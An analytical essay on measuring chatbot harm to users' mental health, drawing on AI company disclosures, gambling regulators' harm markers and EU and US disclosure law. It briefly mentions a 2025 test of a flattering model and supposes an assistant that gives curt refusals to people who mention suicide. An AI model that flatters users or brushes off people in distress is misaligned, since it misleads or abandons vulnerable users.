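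Even if chatbot users were more suicidal than other people, chatbots would not necessarily be the cause, since people in distress may seek them out. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), most young people use chatbots for homework help and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* describes users who told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI during a mental health crisis, points out that human crisis services have barriers of their own.

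A high rate may also be a sign of trust. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that past research has linked suicidal thoughts to feeling like a burden. A person can't burden a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist before she died. A classifier could have detected a crisis that nobody around her knew about. But if having ChatGPT to talk to made her less likely to tell a person, the same conversations were part of the danger, and the weekly rate would count her as one user whether or not that happened.

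This makes the rate a poor target for a company. If an assistant answered every mention of suicide with a curt refusal, people would soon stop mentioning it and the rate would fall. An assistant that responded attentively and helped people find treatment might see its rate rise because more of them confided in it. A regulator that rewarded low rates could therefore end up rewarding curt refusals.

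The rate still shows how many people a company's replies may affect at a dangerous moment, which is a reason to test those replies carefully. A sudden rise after a new model comes out would also deserve investigation. But to establish harm, the company would have to find out what happened after people disclosed their distress.

### Whether distress rises after use

Anthropic's 2025 study compared the tone of people's first three messages with that of their last three, in conversations where they sent at least six. The tone became slightly more positive on average, although it didn't change in a plurality of conversations. Anthropic concluded that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative feelings, but noted that it had measured only language in single conversations. People may also describe a problem in negative terms at first and then discuss it neutrally, without feeling better.

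The classifier was designed to ignore what people were talking about, which is a more serious flaw, at least for crisis conversations. Its instructions include the example of someone who feels peace when thinking about death, which it is supposed to rate as positive. A user who moved from despair to a calm acceptance of suicide would be counted as having improved.

Following flagged users for several weeks would be more informative. The company could then report what share were showing more severe signs, milder signs or none, and what share had stopped writing. People often ask for help when they feel worst, so many will improve whatever the assistant replies. The company would therefore need a comparison group, such as users randomly given a different version of the model.

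### How the assistant replies

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement contains more detail on ChatGPT's replies than on its users:

| | Severe mental health symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
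| Satisfactory replies in an automated test, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Satisfactory replies in the same test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The improvement appears in all three kinds of evidence, which makes it more believable. Its size is uncertain, partly because the clinicians compared the update with a different model and because OpenAI picked hard cases for the tests, so the scores do not describe everyday replies.

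For real use, OpenAI published only the relative improvement, a 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 40% to 14%. If each of the 1.2 million people with suicidal signs received one relevant reply a week, 42,000 would get an unsatisfactory one in the first case and 168,000 in the second. The absolute rate therefore matters more than the percentage improvement. It would also help if someone other than OpenAI defined a satisfactory reply, since the company judged these replies against its own guidelines.

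Outside tests can check part of this. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to point to outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied, according to Geo News, that the testing did not accurately reflect its safeguards because it may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing how often and how quickly it alerts parents in real use.

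### Whether anyone follows a referral

A crisis referral is a message that points the user to a helpline or other human help. The referral rate is the share of crisis-signal conversations in which the assistant gives one. A company could raise this rate to 100% by showing a helpline number whenever anyone sounds sad, but people who see the number every day may stop noticing it. The company should therefore also report how many referrals went to people who showed no signs of crisis.

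Anthropic's 2025 study used a classifier to check whether Claude had sent the user to "authoritative sources, experts, or professionals", a category that includes suicide hotlines but also lawyers and academic research. Anthropic found that such referrals were frequent in counseling conversations, but a reader studying suicide risk would need a separate count of referrals to crisis services.

The follow-up rate is the share of referred users who contact help within a stated time, such as 24 hours. Suppose an assistant refers 750 out of 1,000 people in crisis, and 75 of those referred contact a helpline in that time. The referral rate is 75% and the follow-up rate is 10%, so only 7.5% of the people in crisis have reached help. Neither OpenAI's October 2025 announcement nor Anthropic's studies report how many users followed a referral.

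Companies could measure whether users in crisis get help from someone in several ways, all incomplete. They can count taps on a helpline link, but some people will tap it without talking to anyone, some will call from another phone, and some who ignore it may already have a therapist. A helpline can count the contacts that begin with a link in an assistant, and Anthropic already works with ThroughLine, which provides online crisis support. Assistants can also ask users the next day whether they talked to anyone, though those in the worst state may not answer.

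OpenAI could also report data from Trusted Contact, an optional feature launched in May 2026 that is meant to connect users at risk of suicide with a person they have chosen. It could disclose how many users have named a contact, how often it alerts one, and how often the contact then reaches the user. NPR warns that someone in crisis may find the feature hard to set up, so very few users may have named a contact. OpenAI's human review team won't make up for that at its current size. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

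Many people will decline a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) addresses what happens next. The assistant can repeat the same phone number, end the conversation or keep talking. A company could report how often its assistant does each, and how many of the people who first declined later accepted help.

OpenAI has already published a follow-up figure for break reminders, a less serious case. In nearly half of the teenage conversations where one appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of those chats would have ended by then anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the reminders work. OpenAI could test this by withholding them from a random group. It could not ethically withhold a helpline number from people who may be suicidal, but it could randomly vary the wording or timing and see which version leads more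 people to call.

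## What gambling regulators collect and publish

Online gambling companies, like AI companies, log what each customer does and when, and some of their customers come to serious harm. Gambling law in Great Britain, the Netherlands and France requires the companies to search their records for those customers, and regulators publish some of the results. The companies look for markers of harm, patterns in the records associated with harm in the customer's life.

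### What British operators must do

The Gambling Commission licenses online gambling operators in Great Britain. One of its license conditions, the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, requires them to monitor customers from the moment an account opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) gives examples of each:

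| Indicator | Possible warning signs |
| --- | --- |
| Spending | Large amounts compared with other customers |
| Patterns of spending | Bursts of deposits, or large sums on payday |
| Time | Lengthening sessions, gambling overnight |
| Gambling behavior | Chasing losses, erratic betting |
| Contact from the customer | Angry messages, requests for a bonus after losing |
| Use of control tools | Repeated time-outs, or limits too high to have any effect |
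| Account | Failed deposits, many payment methods, winnings rarely withdrawn |

An operator that finds such signs must act in proportion to their number and strength. It might start with a pop-up message that suggests a deposit limit, then telephone the customer, then require a spending limit or impose one, and finally close the account. Once the signs are strong, the operator must stop sending the customer marketing and bonus offers. After acting, it must check whether its action changed anything. An operator that breaks these rules risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its license.

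The Commission leaves each operator to define a "strong" sign. Many operators used to rely mainly on a threshold for deposits or losses, and the Commission found that they often set it far above what most people can afford. Two operators with identical customers could therefore report very different numbers of people at risk.

The rule's one minimum is that an operator's rate of customer interactions (contacts with customers about their gambling) must be at least in line with the problem gambling rate the Commission publishes for that activity.

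### The latest British figures

Until May 2026 the Gambling Commission published quarterly figures from the largest operators, which cover about 70% of the online market. The last edition, *Market overview* (2026), compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025. Some of the 2025 values below are calculated from the percentage changes it reports.

| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
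| Online slots sessions | about 171 million | 202 million |
| Slots sessions over an hour | about 10.1 million | 8.9 million |
| Share of slots sessions over an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Average slots session | 17 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Customer interactions | about 3.9 million | 5.2 million |

Total playing time hardly changed, from about 48 million hours in early 2025 to about 50 million in early 2026 (the number of sessions multiplied by their average length), although people seemed to be playing in shorter bursts. The Commission warns that some operators had changed how they measure sessions. Ending a session after a shorter pause in play would by itself produce more sessions, fewer long ones and a lower average length. Some of the fall in session length may still be real, because new limits on slots stakes came into force in April and May 2025. Readers can't separate the two explanations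 without data from a quarter in which the operators used both methods.

Customer interactions rose by 32%, while direct contacts by operators fell by 9%. The Gambling Commission attributes the growth in automated interactions to operators refining the algorithms they use to detect markers of harm. It had reported a larger annual rise, 73%, for July to September 2025, again after changes to the algorithms. So the number of interactions can rise steeply even if no more customers are being harmed.

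The figures also suggest that the required minimum is easy to meet. The operators had 13.4 million active accounts in an average month, counting some people more than once, and made 5.2 million interactions in the quarter. The number of interactions far exceeds any plausible number of problem gamblers, but most were automated, and one customer may have received many.

The series began in April 2020 to track gambling during the pandemic. Grewal (2026), in *Closing the chapter on COVID*, explains that the Gambling Commission ended it because operators now file their regulatory returns every quarter, and the two sets of data overlapped. Readers are directed instead to the quarterly industry statistics. The Commission describes the core data in these statistics as revenue and the number of premises, which can't replace data on session length or customer interactions.

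The Commission is also expanding a pilot that collects much more detailed data. According to the Gambling Commission's *Regular Feed of Operator Core Data (ROCD) (Pilot Project)*, operators send a daily record for each account active that day. Each record contains an encrypted customer number, a five-year age band, deposits, withdrawals, the number of bets on each type of product, any use of control tools and the number of marketing contacts. The Commission can use these records to follow the same accounts over time, which it can't do with quarterly totals. The listed fields do not include time spent gambling.

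### The severity index

To find out whether a marker works, researchers need a separate measure of harm. For gambling they usually use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which Canadian researchers published in 2001. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026), a half-yearly report by the Dutch gambling regulator, explains how it works. People answer nine questions about their gambling and its effects on their lives, such as whether they have bet more than they could afford. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "always", so the total runs from 0 to 27:

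- 0 is non-problem gambling;
- 1 or 2 is low risk;
- 3 to 7 is moderate risk;
- 8 or more is high risk, which is often called problem gambling.

The top group is broad, ranging from people who score one point on eight of the questions to people who answer "always" to all nine.

Researchers can give a problem-gambling questionnaire to a sample of account holders and compare the answers with their account records. By treating high scorers as the real cases, they can calculate the sensitivity and specificity of a marker in those records. An AI company that wanted to test its own markers this way would first need a questionnaire that researchers accept as a measure of harm. Researchers do not yet accept the existing scales for chatbot dependence as such a measure.

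### The Dutch control database

The British regulator has mostly relied on totals that operators calculate. In the Netherlands, every online operator must also keep a separate control database, which it fills in nearly real time and which the regulator can access directly, as SBC News' *KSA* (2025) describes. Van der Vorst, Hanswijk and colleagues (2025), in *Dataverzameling en -deling voor onderzoek naar online kansspelen*, a study for the Dutch justice ministry, list the contents. For each player, under a code instead of a name, the database records:

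- every payment into or out of the playing account, with its time and amount;
- every change to the limits in the player's profile, and every time the player exceeds one;
- every intervention by the operator, with the reason for it;
- total stakes and winnings for each type of game.

An AI company could keep almost the same record of time limits and break reminders. The reason for each intervention is especially useful because a regulator can use it to check whether an operator acted on the warning signs it had.

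Direct access did not guarantee good data. The Kansspelautoriteit (2023) found that Holland Casino's database did not meet the technical rules and that the company had not taken the necessary steps to keep its data complete and up to date. Automated checks later found possible faults at every active operator, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch regulator intensifies supervision of gaming operators’ control databases*. The online market opened in October 2021, but the Kansspelautoriteit (2025) did not use the database in its half-yearly reports until April 2025.

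The 2026 edition covers the second half of 2025. The average account lost €73 a month and the median account €47. Some 0.4% of accounts were in use every day. About 0.6% lost more than €1,000 in a month, and these brought in 15% of the operators' revenue. The Kansspelautoriteit puts this group at 50,000 accounts, although 0.6% of the 1.38 million accounts active in an average month is only about 8,300. The larger number would fit if it is the sum of six monthly counts, which could include the same account up to six times. The group could then be anything from about 8,300 accounts that lost more than €1,000 every month to up to 50,000 that did so once.

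Figures per account also understate what each person loses, because many people gamble with several companies. The number of players is estimated from a panel of about 6,000 people who let a research firm monitor their devices. The panel data suggest that players lost €124 a month on average, far more than the €73 per account, and that 21% used four or more licensed operators over the half-year. These estimates are rough, since only about 300 panel members gambled online. After new rules on deposits took effect in October 2024, the number of accounts grew but the number of players did not, and the regulator suspects that some people open extra accounts to get around their limits. Someone who reaches a time limit on ChatGPT can likewise switch to Claude without either company knowing.

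The Netherlands also has a central register through which people can bar themselves from high-risk gambling for at least six months. In December 2025, about 10,500 people joined and 9,000 left. Leaving doesn't always indicate a relapse, because some people leave only to sign up again at once, which locks them out for another six months. An AI company that counted every canceled self-imposed block as a sign of lost control could make the mistake of including people who were renewing theirs.

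Outside researchers have benefited much less from the database than the regulator has. Van der Vorst and colleagues explain that the regulator can't simply pass the records on. Operators must share anonymized data with addiction researchers who ask, but the data has no identifier, so researchers can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person or link the records to other information about the player.

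### The French algorithm

France's gambling regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), continuously receives data on all online gambling through registered accounts. In May 2026 it adopted a formula that uses this data to give each player a risk score. The formula, set out in *Décision n°2026-118 du 19 mai 2026* (2026), has 23 indicators in five groups and covers six months of play with one operator.

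The ANJ doesn't know what players earn, so it often measures losses against a player's own habits. One indicator divides a player's total loss by their average deposit. A €600 loss equals 30 deposits for someone who usually deposits €20, but only two for someone who usually deposits €300. The ANJ uses another indicator to look for chasing, when a player keeps adding money to win back losses. Any three deposits in a row within 24 hours score 2 × (1 − hours ÷ 24) points, where "hours" is the time from the first to the third. Three deposits spread over two hours score about 1.8 points, and three spread over 12 hours score 1.

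Other indicators cover canceled withdrawals, limits raised just after the player reached them, periods of self-exclusion, and accounts that the player closed and replaced. Each group of indicators produces a score that normally runs from 0 to 100, and the ANJ combines the five scores as follows:

total = (10 × money + frequency + activity + limits + 3 × account history) ÷ 10

A player with a total of 24 is flagged as excessive. A money score of 24 is enough on its own, but scores of 100 for both frequency and activity, with zeros elsewhere, give a total of only 20, which is not flagged.

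The ANJ tested the formula against the severity index, under the supervision of four researchers. Money was the best single predictor of excessive gambling. Frequency also predicted it fairly well, but added little beyond money because people who play at all hours usually make many deposits too. The low weight for activity keeps down the scores of professional poker players. A programmer who works with an assistant for ten hours a day is a similar case. Changes to limits predicted little on their own, though they helped with borderline cases. This is a reason to be cautious about treating overridden time limits as a sign of pathological reliance on an assistant.

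In its first results, covering the second half of 2025, the formula flagged 600,000 players, or 8.7% of the total, as highly likely to be problem gamblers (ANJ, 2026). They generated €1.2 billion, or 60% of operators' revenue from registered players. That is about €2,000 each, compared with about €130 for everyone else. The signs were so clear for 300,000 of them that the ANJ considers it imperative for operators to identify them. Operators identified only 89,000 excessive gamblers in 2025, although that was almost three times as many as in 2024.

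The 60% figure should be read with care because the formula gives most of its weight to money, and so tends to flag the players who bring in the most revenue. The ANJ's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024) attributed just over 38% of the sector's revenue to problem gambling, but it used a different method, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a rise. However, the ANJ found that the share calculated with the new formula has risen steadily since 2023.

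The 600,000 figure is also uncertain, and the ANJ says the formula is not meant to measure the exact number of problem gamblers. Its decision gives neither the formula's sensitivity nor its specificity, because the ANJ left the validation results for separate publication. If the formula catches 80% of problem gamblers, the true number is about 670,000 if it wrongly flags 1% of other players, and about 340,000 if it wrongly flags 5%.

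The ANJ can take enforcement action without an accurate total by pointing to particular players whom an operator should have noticed. In a case against an unnamed company, the ANJ's *Décision n°2026-031* (2026) records an argument over 30 players whom the regulator had identified. The company put the players' combined net losses at €190,501.86 and said it had since improved its algorithm and enlarged its player protection team. The ANJ could not have brought the case in this form if it had received only quarterly totals.

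### How the method changes the prevalence

Survey estimates can differ as much as those from algorithms, even when the surveys use the same questionnaire. The Health Survey for England, conducted by interviewers in people's homes, found in 2018 that 0.4% of adults scored 8 or more on the severity index. The Gambling Survey for Great Britain, which people fill in themselves online or on paper, put the figure at 2.5% in 2023. The gambling industry disputes the higher figure.

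People may hide a gambling problem when an interviewer is in the room, which would make the first survey's figure too low. The newer survey's figure could be too high, because people who gamble may be more willing to answer a survey about gambling. In a recent wave, the newer survey received 5,203 usable responses from more than 22,000 addresses, according to Focus Gaming News' *British gambling yield reached £4.5bn in three months ending December 2025*. With so many people not taking part, a difference in willingness to respond can have a large effect. If 1% of adults had a gambling problem and they were two and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey would report about 2.5%.

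The choice of survey also affects how many customer interactions British operators need, because they must compare their interactions with the published rate. An operator with a million customers would need at least 4,000 interactions at a rate of 0.4%, and 25,000 at 2.5%.

An AI company that surveyed its users about harm would face the same problem. It could partly address it by comparing the usage records of people who answered with those of people who didn't. But it still couldn't tell whether, among people with similar usage, those who had been harmed were more likely to answer.

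### Where the comparison with AI assistants holds

Among both gamblers and users of AI assistants, a small group accounts for much of the activity. Companies in both industries can also see changes that customers may not notice or admit, such as longer sessions or more activity at night. AI companies could compare people with their own past behavior, as the French formula does. They could also record the reason for each intervention, as Dutch operators must, and check whether it worked, as British operators must.

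AI companies may have better evidence than gambling operators on some points. An operator learns about a customer's marriage or job only if the customer mentions it to support staff. People tell AI assistants about their marriages and jobs every day, though perhaps only a minority of those in trouble do so.

The comparison is weakest on money. A gambler's losses directly measure at least one kind of harm, even if a rich customer can afford to lose more than a poor one. An hour with an assistant may be useful work, missed sleep or both. This difference matters more because the ANJ, in France, found money to be the best predictor and gave it ten times the weight of frequency. An AI company that copied the formula without the money score would keep only the weaker predictors. It would need another indicator of damage in a person's life, and its logs contain no obvious equivalent.

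Casinos and AI companies also have different incentives. A casino earns more when a customer loses more, so its most valuable customers may be the ones it has a duty to restrain. An AI company that charges a flat monthly fee receives the same amount from someone who uses the assistant for ten minutes a day as from someone who uses it for ten hours, and the heavier user costs far more to serve. The company still gains when subscribers renew, so it has a reason to make the assistant hard to leave. Advertising, or higher prices for heavier use, would bring its incentives closer to a casino's.

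For the same reason, readers would learn little about an assistant from a revenue figure like the French 60%. If every subscriber pays the same price, the heaviest 5% of users bring in 5% of subscription revenue, even if they account for half of the time spent. The company would have to report their share of minutes instead.

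## What social media platforms must disclose

Meta's and YouTube's safety reports include estimates of how often people see content that breaks the company's rules. Steven Adler cited these reports as a precedent for OpenAI. The estimates don't measure the condition of the people who see the content. European law, however, requires the largest services to assess their effects on mental well-being. In the United States, free-speech law limits what a government can make companies publish.

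### How platforms measure prevalence

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, takes a random sample of views, counting one view each time a piece of content appears on someone's screen. Reviewers judge whether the content in each sampled view broke the rules, and Meta publishes the percentage that did. Its first such figure for hate speech on Facebook was 0.10% to 0.11%, for the third quarter of 2020. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate and put it at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020.

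Sampling views is a better way to measure violations than counting deleted posts. A count of deletions doesn't show how many people saw the posts before the company deleted them, while a sample of views gives more weight to posts that more people saw. The sample can also include violations that the company's automatic filters missed.

An AI company could have reviewers label a random sample of conversations in the same way, but measuring rare signs would require a very large sample. If 0.05% of conversations contain a sign of crisis, a sample of 20,000 should include about ten of them, but could easily include four or 17 by chance, so the published rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.085%. Meta has the same difficulty with posts about suicide and self-injury, and has often published only an upper limit on how common they are.

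Prevalence also doesn't measure who sees the content. Suppose five of 10,000 views show posts encouraging self-harm. Five people may have seen one each, or one teenager may have seen all five, and the rate is 0.05% either way. A teenager who watches permitted videos until four in the morning lowers the rate, because those views add to the total but not to the violations.

The accounting firm EY checked Meta's figures in 2022 and found them fairly stated. This kind of audit can show that a company calculated a number correctly, but not that the number measures harm to users.

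### What the Digital Services Act could reveal

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties could produce evidence on compulsive use, from user counts to individual records.

Services must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least once every six months. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT's search feature grew from 11.2 million to 41.3 million such users between two six-month periods, the second ending in March 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. Someone who searches once a month counts the same as someone who searches a hundred times a day, so the figure doesn't show how heavily anyone uses the service. It could be the denominator of a rate for search users, although OpenAI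 warns against using it for anything except compliance with the Act.

At least once a year, the largest services must also assess the "systemic risks" that their design and use create. They must take effective measures against these risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. But the Act does not list the statistics an assessment must contain, so a company can write at length about well-being and leave out the figures that would show whether people are losing control of their use.

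An independent auditor must then check every year whether the company has met its duties. The company selects and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The company sends its risk assessment to the Commission when it is finished, but has up to three months after the audit report to publish it and may remove confidential information first. The first group of platforms came under these duties in August 2023 and published their first assessments in November 2024, about 15 months later.

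Article 40 of the Act could provide the best evidence, because it lets approved researchers request data that the company does not publish. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their research must help explain systemic risks in the EU or assess what the company does about them. The regulator in the country where the company is established decides whether to approve a request. The company can ask for a request to be changed if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

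Detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025, known as a delegated act, brought this system into operation on 29 October 2025. The rules give examples of data that researchers may request, including individual users' engagement histories and the results of tests of new features. A researcher could therefore ask for the distribution of night use among minors, or for the results of an experiment with break reminders. The researcher would still need a survey to find out how the minors slept or did at school.

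Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler right, to data that anyone can already see on a platform, such as public posts, but experience with it has been discouraging. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied any breach, while TikTok said loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

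Access to unpublished data is newer, so there is less evidence on how well it works. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

### The indicators missing from TikTok's assessment

The Commission's case against TikTok shows that a company can file a risk assessment that omits the most relevant statistics. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026.

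In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm its users, including minors and vulnerable adults, and had disregarded "important indicators of compulsive use", such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

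An AI company could calculate both measures from time stamps. Similar measures were modestly higher among the Facebook users who reported a problem. The Commission's announcement gives no values or thresholds for either, so outsiders still can't tell how many minors use TikTok late at night.

The Commission also doubted that TikTok's remedies worked, because the time management tools were easy to dismiss and the parental controls took time and skill to set up. It thought TikTok should change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's break reminders, and a randomized trial could test whether they work.

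TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and promised to challenge them by every available means. According to IT-Online, TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply before any final decision. The Commission could then fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Two more sets of preliminary findings on TikTok followed, one in July on the protection of minors and one in November on "rabbit holes". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the November findings, which concern a feed that keeps recommending videos like those a user has already watched. The videos may be about sadness, isolation or body image, and each could be within TikTok's rules. A prevalence report would then count no violations, however many a depressed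 teenager watched. A chatbot could do similar damage through a hundred acceptable replies about the same worry, and a classifier that judged each message separately would miss it.

In July 2026 the Commission found that Facebook and Instagram, like TikTok, hook users through addictive design, and it demanded changes, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

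### Whether the Act covers conversations with ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It is the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. If publication takes about as long as it did for the first platforms, ChatGPT's first risk assessment will be published around April 2028.

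The assessment may not cover the conversations that matter most here. The Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that this designation leaves the chatbot's conversations largely uncovered. On that reading, the Act applies when a user asks for the names of local election candidates, but perhaps not when the user discusses whom to vote for. It may also not apply when someone talks to ChatGPT every night about a breakup, since those conversations may not trigger any searches.

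Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way to include these conversations. OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the service itself, and they think the chat function arguably qualifies as one. The Commission's announcement gives this argument some support, since the Commission says there that it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and "any related system". But Vermeulen and Lemoine also note a less favorable precedent, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

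In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, also considers the question open. But he expects that the Commission will be able to require in-app measures to protect users' well-being, perhaps including emergency mechanisms for people in immediate danger.

A narrow reading that covers only search would be awkward to apply to time spent. One conversation can contain a web search, a request for comfort and another search, and OpenAI would have to decide which minutes count as search. An assessment of compulsive use based only on those minutes could leave out most of the time a dependent user spends with the assistant.

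The same uncertainty affects researchers. Under a broad reading, they could apply through Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, for records of how long and how often people talk to ChatGPT. Under a narrow reading, they might get only records of searches. Their right to publicly visible data won't help much here, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

Advertising makes the scope more important, because it gives OpenAI a reason to keep people talking to ChatGPT. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that OpenAI must now include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

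### Free-speech limits in the United States

Minnesota has come closest to requiring the statistics that researchers who study compulsive use would want. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which took effect in July 2025, requires social media platforms to post statistics on how actively people use them. Platforms must also describe experiments on 1,000 or more users and publish the results. The law doesn't cover AI assistants, but a similar rule that did would probably have required OpenAI to disclose its April 2025 test of HH, the flattering model.

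Disclosure laws must comply with the First Amendment, which protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own product or service, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The requirement must still be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome. When a law makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

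*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) was decided on this difference. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, harassment, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to explain how they moderated each category and report how many posts they had acted against. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the state's argument that this was only transparency about a product. It held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because the reports would make X take a position on controversial questions, such as which posts count as hate speech. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part. Requirements that did not depend on the contested categories, such as posting the company's terms of service, remained.

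The ruling covered numbers as well as explanations, because platforms had to sort the numbers into the contested categories. A law requiring AI companies to report how many users show "unhealthy emotional reliance" could face the same problem. Researchers don't agree on a definition, and a company could argue that the state was forcing it to call some customers ill. A requirement to report minutes of use at the 99th percentile would be easier to defend, because a company could calculate that figure without judging anyone's health, once it had a rule for counting sessions.

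A few weeks before the X ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a California requirement that companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. Companies would have sent these reports to the state's attorney general rather than the public, but the court still treated them as forced speech. An American law modeled on the EU's risk assessments would therefore be vulnerable to a similar challenge, and keeping the assessments confidential might not protect it.

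A court can block even a requirement to publish a simple factual count. Another California law, on addictive feeds, required platforms to publish the number of minors who used them each year, along with figures on parental consent. In December 2024, a federal judge blocked this requirement because he saw no reason why publishing the figures would reduce minors' use or the harm from it. A state that wanted figures on heavy use of AI assistants would do better to explain their purpose, for instance that they would help parents compare products or help check a company's claim to have reduced the problem.

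Other decisions have been more favorable to disclosure requirements. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidance on radio-frequency exposure. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit found that Florida could probably make platforms publish their rules and tell users how many people had seen their posts. It objected to requiring a detailed justification for every removal because that would be too burdensome for services that remove millions of posts. The Supreme Court set aside the Eleventh Circuit's judgment in 2024 for reasons that had little to do with the general disclosures, so the ruling now carries less weight.

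Statements about health are riskier than either. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have made platforms show young users notices about the effects of social media, a subject on which scientists disagree.

The disclosure requirements most likely to survive a legal challenge cover plain facts about a company's own product, use categories that don't depend on a contested judgment, and have a clear purpose and a manageable burden. Time spent, days active and experiment results fit this description better than rates of dependence. A state might also require a company to publish any rate of emotional reliance it already calculates, using the company's own definition. That would avoid imposing the state's categories, but the company could escape the duty by no longer measuring the rate. None of this is settled, and the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind the courts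 that would hear a challenge to Minnesota's law.

### How platform data has failed

After years of voluntary reports, readers still can't rank the large platforms by safety. Meta and YouTube publish the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules, while TikTok publishes the share of uploaded videos that it removes. Each company also sets its own rules, so it can lower its reported rate by relaxing them. When Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, some posts no longer counted as violations. The European Commission has introduced common templates for the content moderation reports that the Digital Services Act requires, and platforms published their first reports in that format in early 2026. The templates make the counts easier to compare, but they don't cover compulsive use.

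Data given to researchers can also be wrong in ways they can't detect. In 2020 Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how its users interacted with links. It left out about half of the American users, those who had not engaged enough with political pages to show a clear political leaning. Studies of American politics based on it therefore missed many of the least political users. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the data did not match Facebook's new report on its most viewed content. Facebook apologized and blamed a technical error. Researchers found the omission only because the dataset and the report overlapped, which is a good reason to have AI companies publish some figures in more than one form.

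A company with no fixed publication schedule can delay an embarrassing report. Facebook prepared an earlier edition of the report that exposed the error, but held it back. The most viewed link in that edition was a news story about a doctor who died after a COVID vaccination. After the New York Times revealed this in August 2021, Facebook published the edition and said it had wanted to make some fixes first.

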